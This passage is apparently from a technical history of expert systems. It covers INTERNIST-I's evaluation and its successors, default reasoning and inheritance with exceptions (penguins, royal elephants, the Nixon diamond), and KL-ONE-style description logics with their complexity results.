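Miller and colleagues tested the program on difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. They gave it the information available to the expert who discussed each case in the journal, and compared its diagnoses with those of the expert and the hospital's clinicians. Pathologists had confirmed most of the correct diagnoses. A tentative diagnosis counted as correct only if the right disease was at the top of the list.

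| Major diagnoses in 19 cases | INTERNIST-I | Hospital clinicians | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definitive | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Total correct, out of 43 | 25 | 28 | 35 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Incorrect diagnoses made | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program did nearly as well as the hospital clinicians but clearly worse than the discussants, which was a good result for such a simple scoring method in such a broad field. The comparison was not entirely even, because the doctors had worked with the medical knowledge of 1969 and the program's profiles came from reviews of the literature over the following decade.

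Miller and colleagues excluded 23 of their 42 initial cases because the knowledge base lacked at least one of the major diagnoses in each. They estimated that the knowledge base covered 70 to 75 per cent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a typical case involves three major diagnoses, the chance that all three are covered is about 0.75³, or 42 per cent, which is close to the 45 per cent of cases they kept.

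The exclusions were reasonable for a test of the program's reasoning, but they make the results a poor guide to how it would perform in a hospital. The program would have missed at least one major diagnosis in every excluded case. Those cases would also have shown whether it left the missing disease's findings unexplained or attributed them to another disease.

Miller and colleagues sorted the program's errors into eight kinds:

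| Where the fault lay | Kind of error | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base | Missing information | For example, a finding left out of a disease profile |
| Knowledge base | Incorrect information | For example, a wrong evoking strength, frequency or import |
| Knowledge base | No knowledge of anatomy | The program diagnosed a liver tumour instead of pancreatitis because it could not tell which organ was pressing on the stomach |
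| Knowledge base | No measure of severity | The program did not adequately recognize the severity of a patient's low potassium |
| Program | No reasoning about time | All findings went into one list, whatever order they had appeared in |
| Program | Scoring failure | The points did not lead to the correct disease |
| Program | No overview | The program considered one list of competing diseases at a time |
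| Program | Wrong explanation for a finding | The program attributed low potassium to a brain disorder that low potassium can help to bring on |

Wrong explanations were the most common problem, occurring six times. The disease profiles mixed a disease's causes with its effects, so once the program accepted a diagnosis, it treated both as explained and stopped searching for what had produced the causes.

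The problem with time also came from the profiles. *A temporal analysis of QMR* (Aliferis, Cooper, Miller and colleagues, 1996) describes how INTERNIST-I handled time only through ordinary findings, such as a history of a certain disease. Miller gives the example of appendicitis, in which pain typically starts near the navel, moves to the lower right of the abdomen and leads to a fever within hours. A patient with Crohn's disease might have had the fever and the lower pain for a long time before any pain near the navel. The program would receive the same findings for both patients, except that the abdominal pain would be recorded as acute for one and chronic for the other.

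None of these errors came from a disease being in the wrong branch, because the program no longer used branches to choose competing diagnoses. The evaluation tested the method that replaced the tree, so we cannot use its results to judge how well the tree would have done. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

### What the program lost with the tree

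Pople considered the competitor rule one of the main reasons for the program's robust behaviour, but he thought it had a drawback. The lists it produced had no names, and each existed for only one patient. A doctor looking at a list might recognize it as the possible causes of cholestasis and know which tests to order next. The program could not store that knowledge because it had no lasting category to attach it to.

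INTERNIST-I also had no way to check whether it was working on the right list. Pople described a patient with a severe fever, signs of liver and kidney trouble and recent contact with small wild animals. He thought most experienced physicians would immediately consider leptospirosis, an infection that animals carry. INTERNIST-I started with narrower problems and took several rounds to reach it. Pople wrote that such detours rarely led to a wrong conclusion but lengthened consultations and made doctors less willing to accept the program.

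At Ohio State University, B. Chandrasekaran's group kept a tree and used it to control the whole diagnosis. Their program, MDX, treated each category as a small specialist with its own rules. Chandrasekaran (1983) called this method "establish-refine" in *Towards a Taxonomy of Problem Solving Types*. A general specialist first established that the patient was ill, then passed the case to specialists for the liver, the heart and so on. If the liver specialist accepted the case, it called on the specialists below it. If the heart specialist rejected the case, the program ignored every heart disease. MDX therefore applied only a small, relevant set of rules at each step, whereas INTERNIST-I scored every disease that any finding suggested.

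Chandrasekaran answered the objection that the world is not hierarchical by saying that hierarchies are not "out there" and that people impose them to keep control of a problem. When a diagnosis depended on a connection between branches, such as one disease causing another, the specialists could exchange results through a blackboard, a shared store that they could all read and write to. His group also used a separate hierarchy for patient records. If a record mentioned major surgery but not anaesthetics, this hierarchy could infer that the patient had possibly received an anaesthetic, which would give MDX a reason to consider hepatitis. "Liver" appeared in both hierarchies with different knowledge attached, because each served a different task.

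This is a good defence of trees as a way to organize a search, but a blackboard that connects two diseases in different branches does not solve the problem of mononucleosis, which is one disease that belongs in two branches. Chandrasekaran acknowledged that reasoning from multiple perspectives seemed to need something more than a hierarchy. He reported no test of MDX's accuracy in the article. His view was also closer to Pople's than it first appears, since Pople concluded that "there is no one right hierarchy of disease categories" and that a hierarchy's value depends on its use.

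### CADUCEUS

Pople planned for CADUCEUS, the successor to INTERNIST-I, to bring back both the categories and the causal detail. Each disease could have as many parents as it needed, in a polyhierarchy that Pople called a "tangled hierarchy". SNOMED CT also allows multiple parents. Pople also redefined the categories to describe what a disease involved, such as the bile ducts or the liver cells, as well as what caused it. Mononucleosis, for example, could be under both inflammation of the liver and viral infections.

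The causal network in CADUCEUS would let the program check its explanations. INTERNIST-I included vomiting blood in its profile for one form of portal hypertension (high pressure in the vein that supplies the liver). But portal hypertension explains the vomiting only if it has produced swollen veins in the oesophagus that can bleed. CADUCEUS would represent the swollen veins as a separate step and could drop the explanation if an examination found none.

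The group's first program had failed with a detailed network, so Pople added shortcuts called planning links. Each one connected a finding to the narrowest category that contained all its possible causes in one part of the hierarchy. For example, jaundice and pallor can both result from cirrhosis, but the causal chains are long, and Pople counted nine routes from pallor to cirrhosis even in a simplified diagram. Planning links connected both findings directly to the liver branch. The program could start with liver disease as a hypothesis and then search the causal network for a route that would confirm it.

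Even with these shortcuts, the program would need to choose carefully which explanations to explore. Pople estimated that ten partial descriptions of a patient could combine in about ten million ways. He proposed that the program start with the simplest combinations and undo any that later evidence contradicted.

Acquiring the medical knowledge proved a greater obstacle than the search. CADUCEUS needed information on how each disease developed over time and how severe its effects could be, but medical articles described these things inconsistently, if at all. Miller recalls Myers saying that he had already spent a person-decade on the INTERNIST-I knowledge base and did not have "another person-century of work left in his lifetime". Pople had a plausible repair for the hierarchy, but the work of acquiring this knowledge prevented a full-scale test.

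### QMR

In the mid-1980s, Miller and Myers used the existing profiles to build Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a simpler program for personal computers. An INTERNIST-I consultation took 60 to 90 minutes and required an account on a computer at Stanford. Miller had also come to think that few doctors lost all their diagnostic ability in difficult cases, so a program did not need to take over the whole task.

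Doctors could use QMR to answer narrower questions in seconds or minutes. They could look up the findings of a disease, compare a suspected diagnosis with the patient's findings, or search for what might explain a few of those findings together. QMR ranked 135 possible explanations for a fever, a particular heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red blood cell level. Subacute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart, was first, and the list also included combinations such as rheumatoid arthritis with two of its complications.

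This arrangement gave much of the work the tree was meant to do back to the doctor, who chose which findings to consider together and could try another grouping if the first did not help. The profiles remained useful without a complete theory of how to classify diseases, although they needed regular revision. By 2010, the team had spent about 50 person-years building and maintaining them.

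## Inheritance and the problem of exceptions

INTERNIST-I's builders attached a finding to a whole category only if every disease in it could cause the finding. Much of what people know about categories has exceptions. Birds fly, but penguins don't, and an elephant has four legs unless it has lost one. During the 1970s and 1980s, researchers designing general-purpose languages for concept hierarchies wanted to represent this kind of knowledge too. They found it hard to specify what a program should conclude from a hierarchy in which any statement could have exceptions.

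### How inheritance works

A semantic network is a graph with a node for each category or individual and links between them. Suppose a network has is-a links from "dog" to "mammal" and from "mammal" to "animal", and its author has attached "breathes" to "animal". If a user adds Fido as a dog, the program can follow the links upward and conclude that Fido breathes, which is called inheritance. Inheritance lets the author state each property once, at the most general category it applies to, and correct any mistake in one place.

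Frames pass on their slot contents in the same way, and a slot can have a default. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter, in *On Reasoning by Default* (1978), gave an example from the frame language KRL. In a travel program, the frame for a person had a home town slot that defaulted to Palo Alto. Reiter pointed out that the program cannot safely use the default just because the slot is empty. If the knowledge base also has a rule that people live in the city where their employer is, the program may be able to deduce the right town. It should use the default only after trying and failing to do so.

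Programs also drew negative conclusions from missing links in a network. If asked whether Fido is a reptile, a program finds no path from "dog" to "reptile" and answers no, even though the network does not state that mammals and reptiles are separate. Builders can therefore leave out a vast number of negative statements, but Reiter stressed that this presumes perfect knowledge of the subject. If a tree listed mononucleosis only under lymph node diseases, a program would conclude that it is not a liver infection.

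### Why hierarchies need exceptions

An elephant that loses a leg or is painted yellow is still an elephant. If everything a knowledge base attached to "elephant" had to be true of every elephant, it could not include "four legs" or "grey". The program would then have no information about an elephant's legs or colour unless someone had entered it for that particular animal.

Exceptions are hard to express in ordinary logic. "All birds fly", "all penguins are birds" and "no penguin flies" contradict each other as soon as the knowledge base contains a penguin. A knowledge engineer could instead write that all birds fly except penguins, ostriches, fledglings and so on. But Reiter showed that a program given only the fact that Tweety is a bird could not then conclude that Tweety flies, because it would first have to prove that Tweety is not a penguin, an ostrich or any of the other exceptions.

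Designers of networks therefore let a lower node cancel a property from above. A designer attaches "flies" to "bird" and "does not fly" to "penguin", and the program uses the lower statement. Many systems implemented this with a shortest-path rule, which takes the nearest answer. *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning* (Reiter and Criscuolo, 1980) states that, under this rule, an individual inherits a property if there is a path from the individual to the property and no path of equal or shorter length to its opposite.

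### Three test networks

The rule works for penguins. Suppose Chilly is a penguin. The path from Chilly through "penguin" to "does not fly" has two links, and the path from Chilly through "penguin" and "bird" to "flies" has three, so the program concludes that Chilly does not fly.

David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, used the example of Clyde, a royal elephant, to show how easily the rule goes wrong. Elephants are grey, but royal elephants, which are a kind of elephant, are not. Clyde is two links from "not grey" and three from "grey", so the program again gets the right answer.

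Now suppose someone adds a link stating that Clyde is an elephant. This already followed from the other links, so it should make no difference. But it creates a path of two links from Clyde through "elephant" to "grey". The two answers are now equally near, and the program cannot conclude anything about Clyde's colour. If the author then makes the hierarchy more detailed by inserting "parade elephant" between Clyde and "royal elephant", "not grey" is three links away while "grey" is still two, and the program wrongly concludes that Clyde is grey. Every link is correct, but the program treats the number of links as a measure of how specific a statement is.

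The third network, the Nixon diamond, is named for its shape and for Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not. Both answers are two links from Nixon, so the shortest-path rule gives no conclusion. This seems right because neither category is more specific than the other.

That success also depends on the number of links in each route. Reiter and Criscuolo considered a version in which Republicans are typically hawks and no hawk is a pacifist. The route through "Republican" now has three links and the route through "Quaker" still has two, so the program concludes that the person is a pacifist. But the extra link is not evidence about which group better predicts the views of a person who belongs to both.

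### Default logic

Without an agreed account of what the links meant, researchers had only their intuitions to tell them whether a program's answer was right. Reiter's default logic, published in 1980, supplied such an account. It divides a knowledge base into hard facts, which have no exceptions, and default rules. The rule that birds typically fly looks like this:

Bird(x) : Fly(x) / Fly(x)

The part before the colon is the prerequisite, the part between the colon and the slash is the justification, and the part after the slash is the conclusion. If the program's facts and conclusions include "x is a bird", and "x flies" is consistent with the rest of them, the program may conclude that x flies. If later information rules this out, the program has to withdraw the conclusion.

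When "penguins do not fly" is a hard fact, this single default handles both Tweety and Chilly. The program concludes that Tweety flies because nothing contradicts this, without having to prove that Tweety is not a penguin. The default does not apply to Chilly because the facts already imply that she does not fly.

Testing for consistency could still be very slow if the program had to check every possible exception. Reiter and Criscuolo suggested using the network as an index. The program starts at Tweety and searches upward along the exception-free links for "does not fly". If it finds no such path, it can assume that she flies, without checking whether she is a penguin, an ostrich or dead. They thought this feasible because hierarchies tend to be shallow.

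The rule that penguins do not fly may itself have exceptions. *Notes on Default Reasoning* (Shapiro, 2004) gives the example of flying penguins. This rule and the rule that birds fly are then both defaults. The program can apply either one to Chilly, and whichever it applies first blocks the other. Each choice leads to a different extension, Reiter's term for a set of beliefs that someone could reasonably hold given the facts and the defaults. Default logic accepts both extensions, although anyone who knows about penguins would choose the one in which Chilly does not fly.

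The author can remove the unwanted extension by writing the exception into the general rule:

Bird(x) : Fly(x) ∧ ¬Penguin(x) / Fly(x)

This version of the bird rule applies only if it is also consistent to believe that x is not a penguin. It works, but the author must edit the rule again for every other kind of bird that typically does not fly.

Reiter had claimed that all naturally occurring defaults could take the simple form, in which the justification and the conclusion are the same. He and Criscuolo withdrew this claim, writing that it held only if one ignored interactions between defaults. The more complicated form lacks some of the good properties of the simple one. In *Formalizing Non-Monotonic Reasoning Systems*, Etherington (1983) gave an example with three rules: conclude A unless B, conclude B unless C, and conclude C unless A. Applying one rule always leaves another that ought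 to apply, but applying any two breaks the condition of at least one, so the rules have no extension. Etherington could not find a natural situation with this pattern, and he described a large class of theories that always have an extension.

Etherington and Reiter (1983) gave networks a precise meaning by translating them into default logic. Etherington (1987), in *More On Inheritance Hierarchies with Exceptions*, adapted the translation to Touretzky's networks. A link from the category "penguin" to "bird" becomes a default, Penguin(x) : Bird(x) / Bird(x), whereas a link from Chilly to "penguin" becomes a plain fact. A link to the opposite of a property becomes a default with a negative conclusion. The translation provides a minimum standard of correctness by requiring everything a program concludes from a network to belong to a single extension, since mixing conclusions from different extensions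 could produce a contradiction. The standard does not identify which extension to prefer when there are several.

### Inferential distance

Touretzky compared categories instead of counting links. Suppose an individual could inherit a property from one category and its opposite from another. If the network has a path from one category up to the other but none back, the lower category is more specific, and the program uses the property from that category. If neither is below the other, the program draws no conclusion. Touretzky called this ordering inferential distance.

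The program concludes that Clyde is not grey because "royal elephant" is below "elephant". Adding a link from Clyde to "elephant" doesn't change the answer, since the two categories stay where they are. The method also handles exceptions to exceptions. In an example Etherington used, molluscs normally have shells, cephalopods are molluscs that normally don't, and nautili are cephalopods that do. The program concludes that a nautilus called Fred has a shell and that a cephalopod not identified as a nautilus doesn't.

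The table compares the three methods, treating every link between categories as a default.

| Network | Shortest path | Default logic | Inferential distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chilly the penguin | Does not fly | Two extensions | Does not fly |
| Clyde the royal elephant | Not grey | Two extensions | Not grey |
| Clyde, with a redundant link to "elephant" | No conclusion | Two extensions | Not grey |
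| Clyde, with the redundant link and "parade elephant" added | Grey | Two extensions | Not grey |
| Nixon diamond | No conclusion | Two extensions | No conclusion |
| Nixon diamond, with "hawk" added | Pacifist | Two extensions | No conclusion |

Etherington proved that the facts Touretzky's method returns about individuals always lie within one extension of the translated network, so the method meets the minimum standard. The method is also practical. No program can be guaranteed to find all the correct conclusions in the general form of default logic, however long it runs. Touretzky showed that if a program first prepared a network by adding logically redundant links, a fast, simple search would then return the right answers. In Clyde's case, a direct link to "not grey" would be enough. However, the number of added links can grow with the square of the size of the network, and the program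 has to repeat the preparation after every change.

Researchers had hoped that parallel hardware would make inheritance even faster. Etherington and Reiter concluded that their own algorithm apparently could not run on designs such as NETL, in which many simple processors pass markers along the links. *Parallelism in Inheritance Hierarchies with Exceptions* (1985) proposed a different parallel design to avoid this problem.

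David Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, defined "more specific" without referring to links. Suppose Edna is an emu, birds typically fly and emus typically don't. One explanation implies that Edna flies, and the other that she doesn't. Poole compares them by considering whether each would still work if we knew less about her. If we knew only that Edna was a bird, the first explanation would still work and the second would not. No comparable fact would support only the second, so the second is more specific and the program should prefer it. Under this definition, an author can add emus without editing the rule about birds. Poole admitted that his definition could give counterintuitive results when a conclusion depended on several conflicts, and that some subjects might need their own grounds for preferring one explanation to another.

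### What the author still has to decide

None of these methods can settle the Nixon diamond, because the network does not contain the information needed to do so. The designer can choose how the program handles such cases. A credulous program picks one extension and accepts everything in it, so it may conclude that Nixon is a pacifist. A sceptical program accepts only what is true in every extension, so it draws no conclusion about whether he is a pacifist.

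Scepticism is safer when a wrong answer would do harm, but a sceptical program still needs a way to prefer more specific rules. If both rules about flight are defaults and the program gives all extensions equal weight, it will draw no conclusion about whether Chilly flies, although the network contains a good reason to infer that she doesn't. A credulous program might pick the extension in which she flies.

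A conflict can have the same structure as the Nixon diamond and still have a clear answer. In Reiter and Criscuolo's example, John is an adult and a full-time student. Adults are typically employed and full-time students typically are not, and most people would assume that John has no job. If the network has no link between "full-time student" and "adult", inferential distance gives no conclusion. Whoever builds the network has to notice the overlap and record which rule takes precedence.

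Inheritance can also lead to a wrong conclusion when no links in the network conflict. All 21-year-olds are adults, and adults are typically married, so a program that follows the links will conclude that a 21-year-old is married. Similarly, high school dropouts are typically adults and adults are typically employed, but we wouldn't want to assume that a dropout is employed, or that a dropout isn't. Touretzky's networks had a "no-conclusion" link, which stopped a property from passing down without asserting its opposite, but the person building the network still had to realise that one was needed.

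In ordinary logic, adding a true statement to an accurate description of the world leaves the description accurate. Reiter and Criscuolo pointed out that this is not so with defaults, because a new default that is reasonable on its own can combine with old ones to produce an unwarranted conclusion. They proposed a tool that would search for pairs of defaults with opposite conclusions. If it could not prove that the categories covered by the two defaults never overlapped, it would ask the knowledge base's author whether something in both typically had the property, typically lacked it, or neither. A knowledge base with 100 defaults has 4,950 pairs, although only those with opposite conclusions could need an answer.

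This makes a hierarchy with exceptions hard to extend, which was the first of McCarthy's two complaints about expert systems. The difficulty would remain even if experts had given correct information and engineers had recorded it accurately, so it is a fault of the representation, not of knowledge acquisition. Reiter and Criscuolo, Etherington and Poole all argued from small invented examples and did not count how often such conflicts occurred in a real knowledge base, so their work does not establish how much the difficulty affected working systems.

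Researchers kept working on the problem of exceptions long after the expert-system boom. In *What's in a Default?*, James Delgrande looks back over 30 years of this work and describes a routine he calls "test-and-refine", in which researchers proposed a method, showed that it handled the known troublesome examples, and modified it when they met new ones. He thinks they paid too little attention to what a statement such as "birds fly" means. In a textbook passage quoted by Shapiro, Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque call a simple, broadly applicable and intuitively correct account of default reasoning perhaps "the open problem" in knowledge representation. Sacco (2024) was still studying how to represent exceptions, using the example of Po, whom we might expect to eat meat until we learn that Po is a panda.

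### Brachman's objection to cancellation

Brachman, who worked on languages for defining concepts, raised a more basic objection in *I Lied About the Trees* (1985). He argued that allowing properties to be cancelled made an important kind of concept impossible to represent. The title comes from a riddle: what is big and grey, has a trunk and lives in the trees? The answer is an elephant, and the person asking lied about the trees.

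He first argues that if a lower node can cancel any property, then "elephants have four legs" describes only a typical elephant. The same goes for every other property attached to "elephant", including having a trunk and being an animal, so nothing in the network is true of all elephants.

Without universal statements, the network cannot contain definitions, because a definition gives conditions that every member must meet and that are together enough for membership. This affects concepts that are easy to define, such as "triangle", as well as those that are hard to define, such as "elephant". An author can attach "three sides" to "triangle", but the language still allows someone to add a triangle with four sides, or to place "kettle" under "elephant" and cancel the legs, the ears and everything else that doesn't fit.

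Composite concepts then also lose their meaning. People understand "three-legged elephant" from its parts. In a network with cancellation, the builder creates a node below "elephant" and replaces four legs with three. But three is also just a default, so a further node can cancel it, giving a three-legged elephant with four legs. The node's name is suggestive, but its meaning does not follow from "elephant" and "three-legged".

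Finally, the program cannot decide what belongs under the new node. If a user describes Clyde as an elephant with three legs, a person can see that he is a three-legged elephant. The program has no sufficient condition for membership, so someone must link Clyde to the node by hand before he can inherit its properties.

Brachman accepted that AI programs need defaults. He objected to languages that offered nothing else, and his objection does not apply equally to all the systems described above. Default logic separates hard facts from defaults, and Poole's system also allows both. In either system, a knowledge-base author can state as a hard fact that something is a three-legged elephant if and only if it is an elephant and has three legs. "Elephants typically have four legs" can remain a default, which the program will not apply to an animal known to have three.

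Touretzky's networks were more vulnerable because every link between categories allowed exceptions. Etherington acknowledged that Brachman and others considered this a serious shortcoming. He wrote that strict links could clearly be added, but that he had "no idea what the computational cost would be". The repair for conflicting defaults was therefore fast partly because it left out the strict links that definitions need.

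### Whether everyday categories have definitions

A defender of cancellation could reply that most everyday categories have no definitions in the first place. The best evidence for this view came from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who asked people in the 1970s to rate various things as examples of a category. They rated a robin as a very good example of a bird and a penguin as a poor one. In related experiments, people were quicker to confirm that typical members belonged to a category.

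Rosch and Carolyn Mervis followed this up in 1975 by asking students to list the attributes of 20 members of each of six categories, including fruit, furniture and vehicles. No category had more than one attribute common to all 20 members, so the lists offered almost no basis for a strict definition of a category such as "furniture". The members instead resembled each other in overlapping ways, and people considered those that shared the most attributes with the rest to be the most typical.

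Ratings of how well an example fits a category are weaker evidence than attribute lists, because a category can have better and worse examples and still have a sharp boundary. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rated 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although "odd number" has an exact definition. Some people gave these ratings after saying that a number is either odd or not. The lists are also imperfect evidence, because people may leave out an attribute that is too obvious to mention.

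Exceptions have to apply to one property at a time, which cancellation allows. It would therefore also be a mistake to replace definitions with a single typical member and judge everything by its resemblance to that member. Delgrande notes that a penguin is not a normal bird, yet we still expect it to have feathers because birds have feathers. Every human being is unusual in some respect, and we still make assumptions about their other properties.

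Expert systems needed both concepts with strict definitions and concepts with typical properties that some members lack. In Clancey's account of MYCIN's reasoning, "leukopenia" means a low white blood cell count, which a program can identify from a laboratory result. A representation language in which every property is a default cannot express that definition. Alcoholic hepatitis is closer to Rosch's categories, since patients share many findings without all having the same ones. They are usually jaundiced, for example, but a language that forbids exceptions cannot express this.

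## Strict definitions and automatic classification

KL-ONE, a system for representing knowledge that first appeared in 1977, allowed no exceptions. It grew out of Brachman's doctoral dissertation, and the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman first used it in a program for understanding English and another for presenting information. Users wrote definitions, and a program called a classifier worked out from them which concepts belonged under which, so in principle nobody had to decide where a new category should go.

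### Primitive and defined concepts

Brachman and Schmolze (1985), in *An Overview of the KL-ONE Knowledge Representation System*, explain the two kinds of concept with an example from geometry. "Triangle" is a defined concept, because "a polygon with exactly three sides" defines it completely. "Polygon" is a primitive concept in their example. Its description requires at least three sides, all of them line segments, but is not meant as a complete definition. The classifier cannot infer that a figure is a polygon from its sides alone, because a figure with three straight sides might not be closed. Once a user specifies that a figure is a polygon with three sides, the system can classify it as a triangle.

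One concept subsumes another if their definitions guarantee that every member of the second is also a member of the first. The classifier places each new concept below everything that subsumes it and above everything it subsumes. In another of Brachman and Schmolze's examples, the knowledge base defines a Starfleet message as one whose senders are all Starfleet commanders, and a private message as one with exactly one recipient. If a user describes a message that meets both conditions, the classifier places it below both concepts, although the user mentioned neither. The classifier ignores the concepts' names, which are only for human readers.

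Brachman's argument against cancellation is especially strong for automatic classification, because if an author could cancel an elephant's inherited number of legs, a classifier could put "three-legged elephant" either above or below "four-legged elephant". Brachman and Schmolze wanted to keep typical properties outside the hierarchy, in separate default rules like Reiter's, but had not yet implemented these rules.

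Some researchers saw a classifier as a way to make rule-based systems easier to maintain. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, combined rules with LOOM, a descendant of KL-ONE, and illustrated the benefits with small examples. One example defines a successful father as a father whose children are all college graduates. If a user enters John as a successful father and Angela as his child, the classifier infers that Angela is a college graduate, and any rule about college graduates can then apply to her. The person writing the rule does not have to list the ways someone might turn out to be a graduate.

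### Classifying bacterial pneumonia

EL, a later and much simpler description logic, is enough to show how classification works. Sandewall (2010), in *Description Logic and Defeasible Inheritance*, calls the standard notation of description logics "awful", but EL needs only a few symbols. The symbol ⊓ means "and", and ∃site.Lung describes anything that has some site that is a lung. The symbol ≡ introduces a definition, and ⊑ means that everything on the left also belongs on the right. A simplified terminology might contain these four statements:

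1. Inflammation ⊑ Disease
2. Pneumonia ≡ Inflammation ⊓ ∃site.Lung
3. BacterialPneumonia ≡ Pneumonia ⊓ ∃cause.Bacterium
4. LungDisease ≡ Disease ⊓ ∃site.Lung

"Inflammation" is primitive here because the first statement gives a necessary condition for being an inflammation but no way to recognise one. The other three are definitions, and none of them states that pneumonia is a lung disease.

To classify bacterial pneumonia, a program can first replace "Pneumonia" in statement 3 with its definition:

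BacterialPneumonia ≡ Inflammation ⊓ ∃site.Lung ⊓ ∃cause.Bacterium

It then adds what follows from the primitive concepts. Every inflammation is a disease, so bacterial pneumonia is a disease as well.

Next, the program checks the conditions for every other defined concept. A lung disease must be a disease and have a lung as a site. Bacterial pneumonia meets both conditions, so "lung disease" subsumes it. Bacterial pneumonia also meets both conditions for pneumonia. The same procedure shows that pneumonia is a lung disease. A lung disease is not necessarily pneumonia, because its definition does not require inflammation.

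Finally, the program removes links that follow from others. For example, bacterial pneumonia goes directly under pneumonia, which goes under both lung disease and inflammation, so the program removes the direct link from bacterial pneumonia to lung disease.

Now suppose an author adds a fifth statement:

5. BacterialDisease ≡ Disease ⊓ ∃cause.Bacterium

The classifier makes this a second parent of bacterial pneumonia. INTERNIST-I's builders had to choose one branch for mononucleosis, and would have faced the same choice with any category they added later. With definitions, a disease can have as many parents as it qualifies for, and the author doesn't have to notice them all. But people still have to place the primitive concepts by hand. If nobody had written statement 1, the classifier would not have recognised pneumonia as a disease.

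### The cost of one more construct

The classifier compares definitions repeatedly, so each comparison needs to be fast. Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, showed how easily a language designer can make it slow. They studied a small language called FL, which has four ways of building descriptions:

| Construct | Example | Meaning |
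|---|---|---|
| AND | (AND adult male person) | Something that is an adult, a male and a person |
| ALL | (ALL child doctor) | Something all of whose children are doctors |
| SOME | (SOME child) | Something with at least one child |
| RESTR | (RESTR child male) | The relation "male child", or son |

Without RESTR, the language is called FL⁻, and a simple method can test whether description A subsumes description B. The program first removes any nested ANDs and combines everything each description requires of all the fillers of one role, such as all the children. It then looks for a part of B that matches each part of A. If both parts begin with ALL, it compares their contents in the same way. The time this takes grows at most with the square of the length of the descriptions.

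With the addition of RESTR, parts of a description can together imply something that no part implies alone. Brachman and Levesque give the example of a person whose children are all rich and whose rich children are all doctors, so all of this person's children must be doctors. The program has to combine both parts to infer this, and longer descriptions can require far more complicated combinations.

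Brachman and Levesque proved that subsumption in FL is co-NP-complete. Their proof translates any two statements of propositional logic into FL descriptions, so that one description subsumes the other exactly when one statement implies the other. A fast method for subsumption would therefore also test implication quickly, and computer scientists strongly believe that no method can do this in every case. For a description with 100 parts, a program whose steps grow with the square of the number of parts would take about 10,000 steps, while one that may have to try every combination could take 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

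They called this sudden change a "computational cliff" and warned designers not to trust their intuitions about it. Two other additions to FL⁻ seemed at least as likely to cause such a change but did not. One let users specify a minimum number of children, and the other let them combine roles to describe grandchildren.

### Nebel and Schmidt-Schauß

The difficulty soon appeared in working systems. Peter Patel-Schneider, who designed the KL-ONE descendant KANDOR, had conjectured that its classifier could find every subsumption in reasonable time. In *Computational Complexity of Terminological Reasoning in BACK*, Nebel (1988) disproved this for both KANDOR and BACK, a system he worked on in Berlin.

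Nebel's argument relies on counting. Suppose a company's officers include at least two directors, who each speak at least three languages, and at least one founder, and that no founder speaks more than two. Nobody can be both a director and a founder, so the company must have at least three officers. This case is easy, but with many overlapping groups the program has to work out which people could be the same to find the smallest possible number of officers. Nebel showed that this is at least as hard as a known problem about splitting a set in two, for which nobody has a fast general method. He concluded that a complete classifier would be intractable for any language of reasonable expressive power. Designers could either severely restrict the language or use a fast classifier that missed some subsumptions. *A Four-Valued Semantics for Frame-Based Description Languages* proposed a third option,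 a weaker logic in which fewer subsumptions count as valid.

Definitions can also require a lot of computation. Suppose each concept in a terminology mentions the previous one twice, once in a condition on all of a person's parents and once in a condition on all of the person's children. Replacing each name with its definition doubles the length every time, so after 20 definitions the last concept contains over a million copies of the first. *Attributive concept descriptions with complements* (Schmidt-Schauß and Smolka, 1991) describes Nebel's later result that subsumption is intractable even for the weakest of the languages then under study once it takes a terminology's definitions into account. Subsumption in FL⁻ is fast only when the descriptions being compared contain no defined names. A designer therefore could not make these languages fast in every case just by removing constructs.

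The original KL-ONE had a worse problem because it let an author require two chains of relationships to lead to the same things. Brachman and Schmolze used this construct, called a role value map, to define an important message as one whose sender is its recipient's immediate supervisor. Schmidt-Schauß (1988), in *Subsumption in KL-ONE is Undecidable*, proved that no program can settle every question of subsumption in a language with role value maps, however long it runs. He did this by translating the word problem for groups into a question about KL-ONE concepts. The word problem is to determine whether an equation between two strings of symbols follows from a given list of such equations, and mathematicians had proved in the 1950s that no general procedure can solve it.

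In practice, this meant that every KL-ONE classifier would miss some subsumptions. Brachman and Schmolze already knew that theirs did, and reported that the gaps had not caused problems in applications. Schmidt-Schauß advised designers to allow role value maps only for relationships that have a single value, such as a person's mother. Later description logics dropped the unrestricted form.

All these results concern the worst case. They show that no designer can guarantee a quick and complete answer to every question, but not how often users will get a slow answer.

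### Doyle and Patil's objection

Levesque and Brachman had argued that a general-purpose system must respond in time for the most critical applications, and should therefore leave out any construct that could prevent this. Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, replied that designers were mistaken to seek such a guarantee, because the resulting languages could not express many ordinary concepts and so were no longer general-purpose.

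Several examples of definitions that the restricted languages could not express come from medicine. Secondary hypertension is high blood pressure with one of several known causes, such as kidney disease or a drug, and essential hypertension is high blood pressure without any of them. The first definition needs "or" and the second needs "not", and the languages had neither. They also could not define a person at risk of infection as anyone who had been in contact with someone infected or at risk, because this definition refers to itself.

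In NIKL, a successor to KL-ONE, an author could try to work around the lack of negation by declaring that "happy" and "unhappy" were mutually exclusive and together covered every emotional state. But the classifier did not use these declarations when it compared definitions. Since nothing else distinguished "unhappy" from "emotional state", it merged the two concepts.

An author who cannot define a concept has to enter it as a primitive, and the classifier can do little with primitives. Doyle and Patil called such concepts "fake" primitives. These primitives add to the many concepts, such as "cat", that probably have no strict definition in any language. A user could describe a four-legged, furry animal with claws in great detail, and the classifier would not classify it as a cat unless someone stated that it was one.

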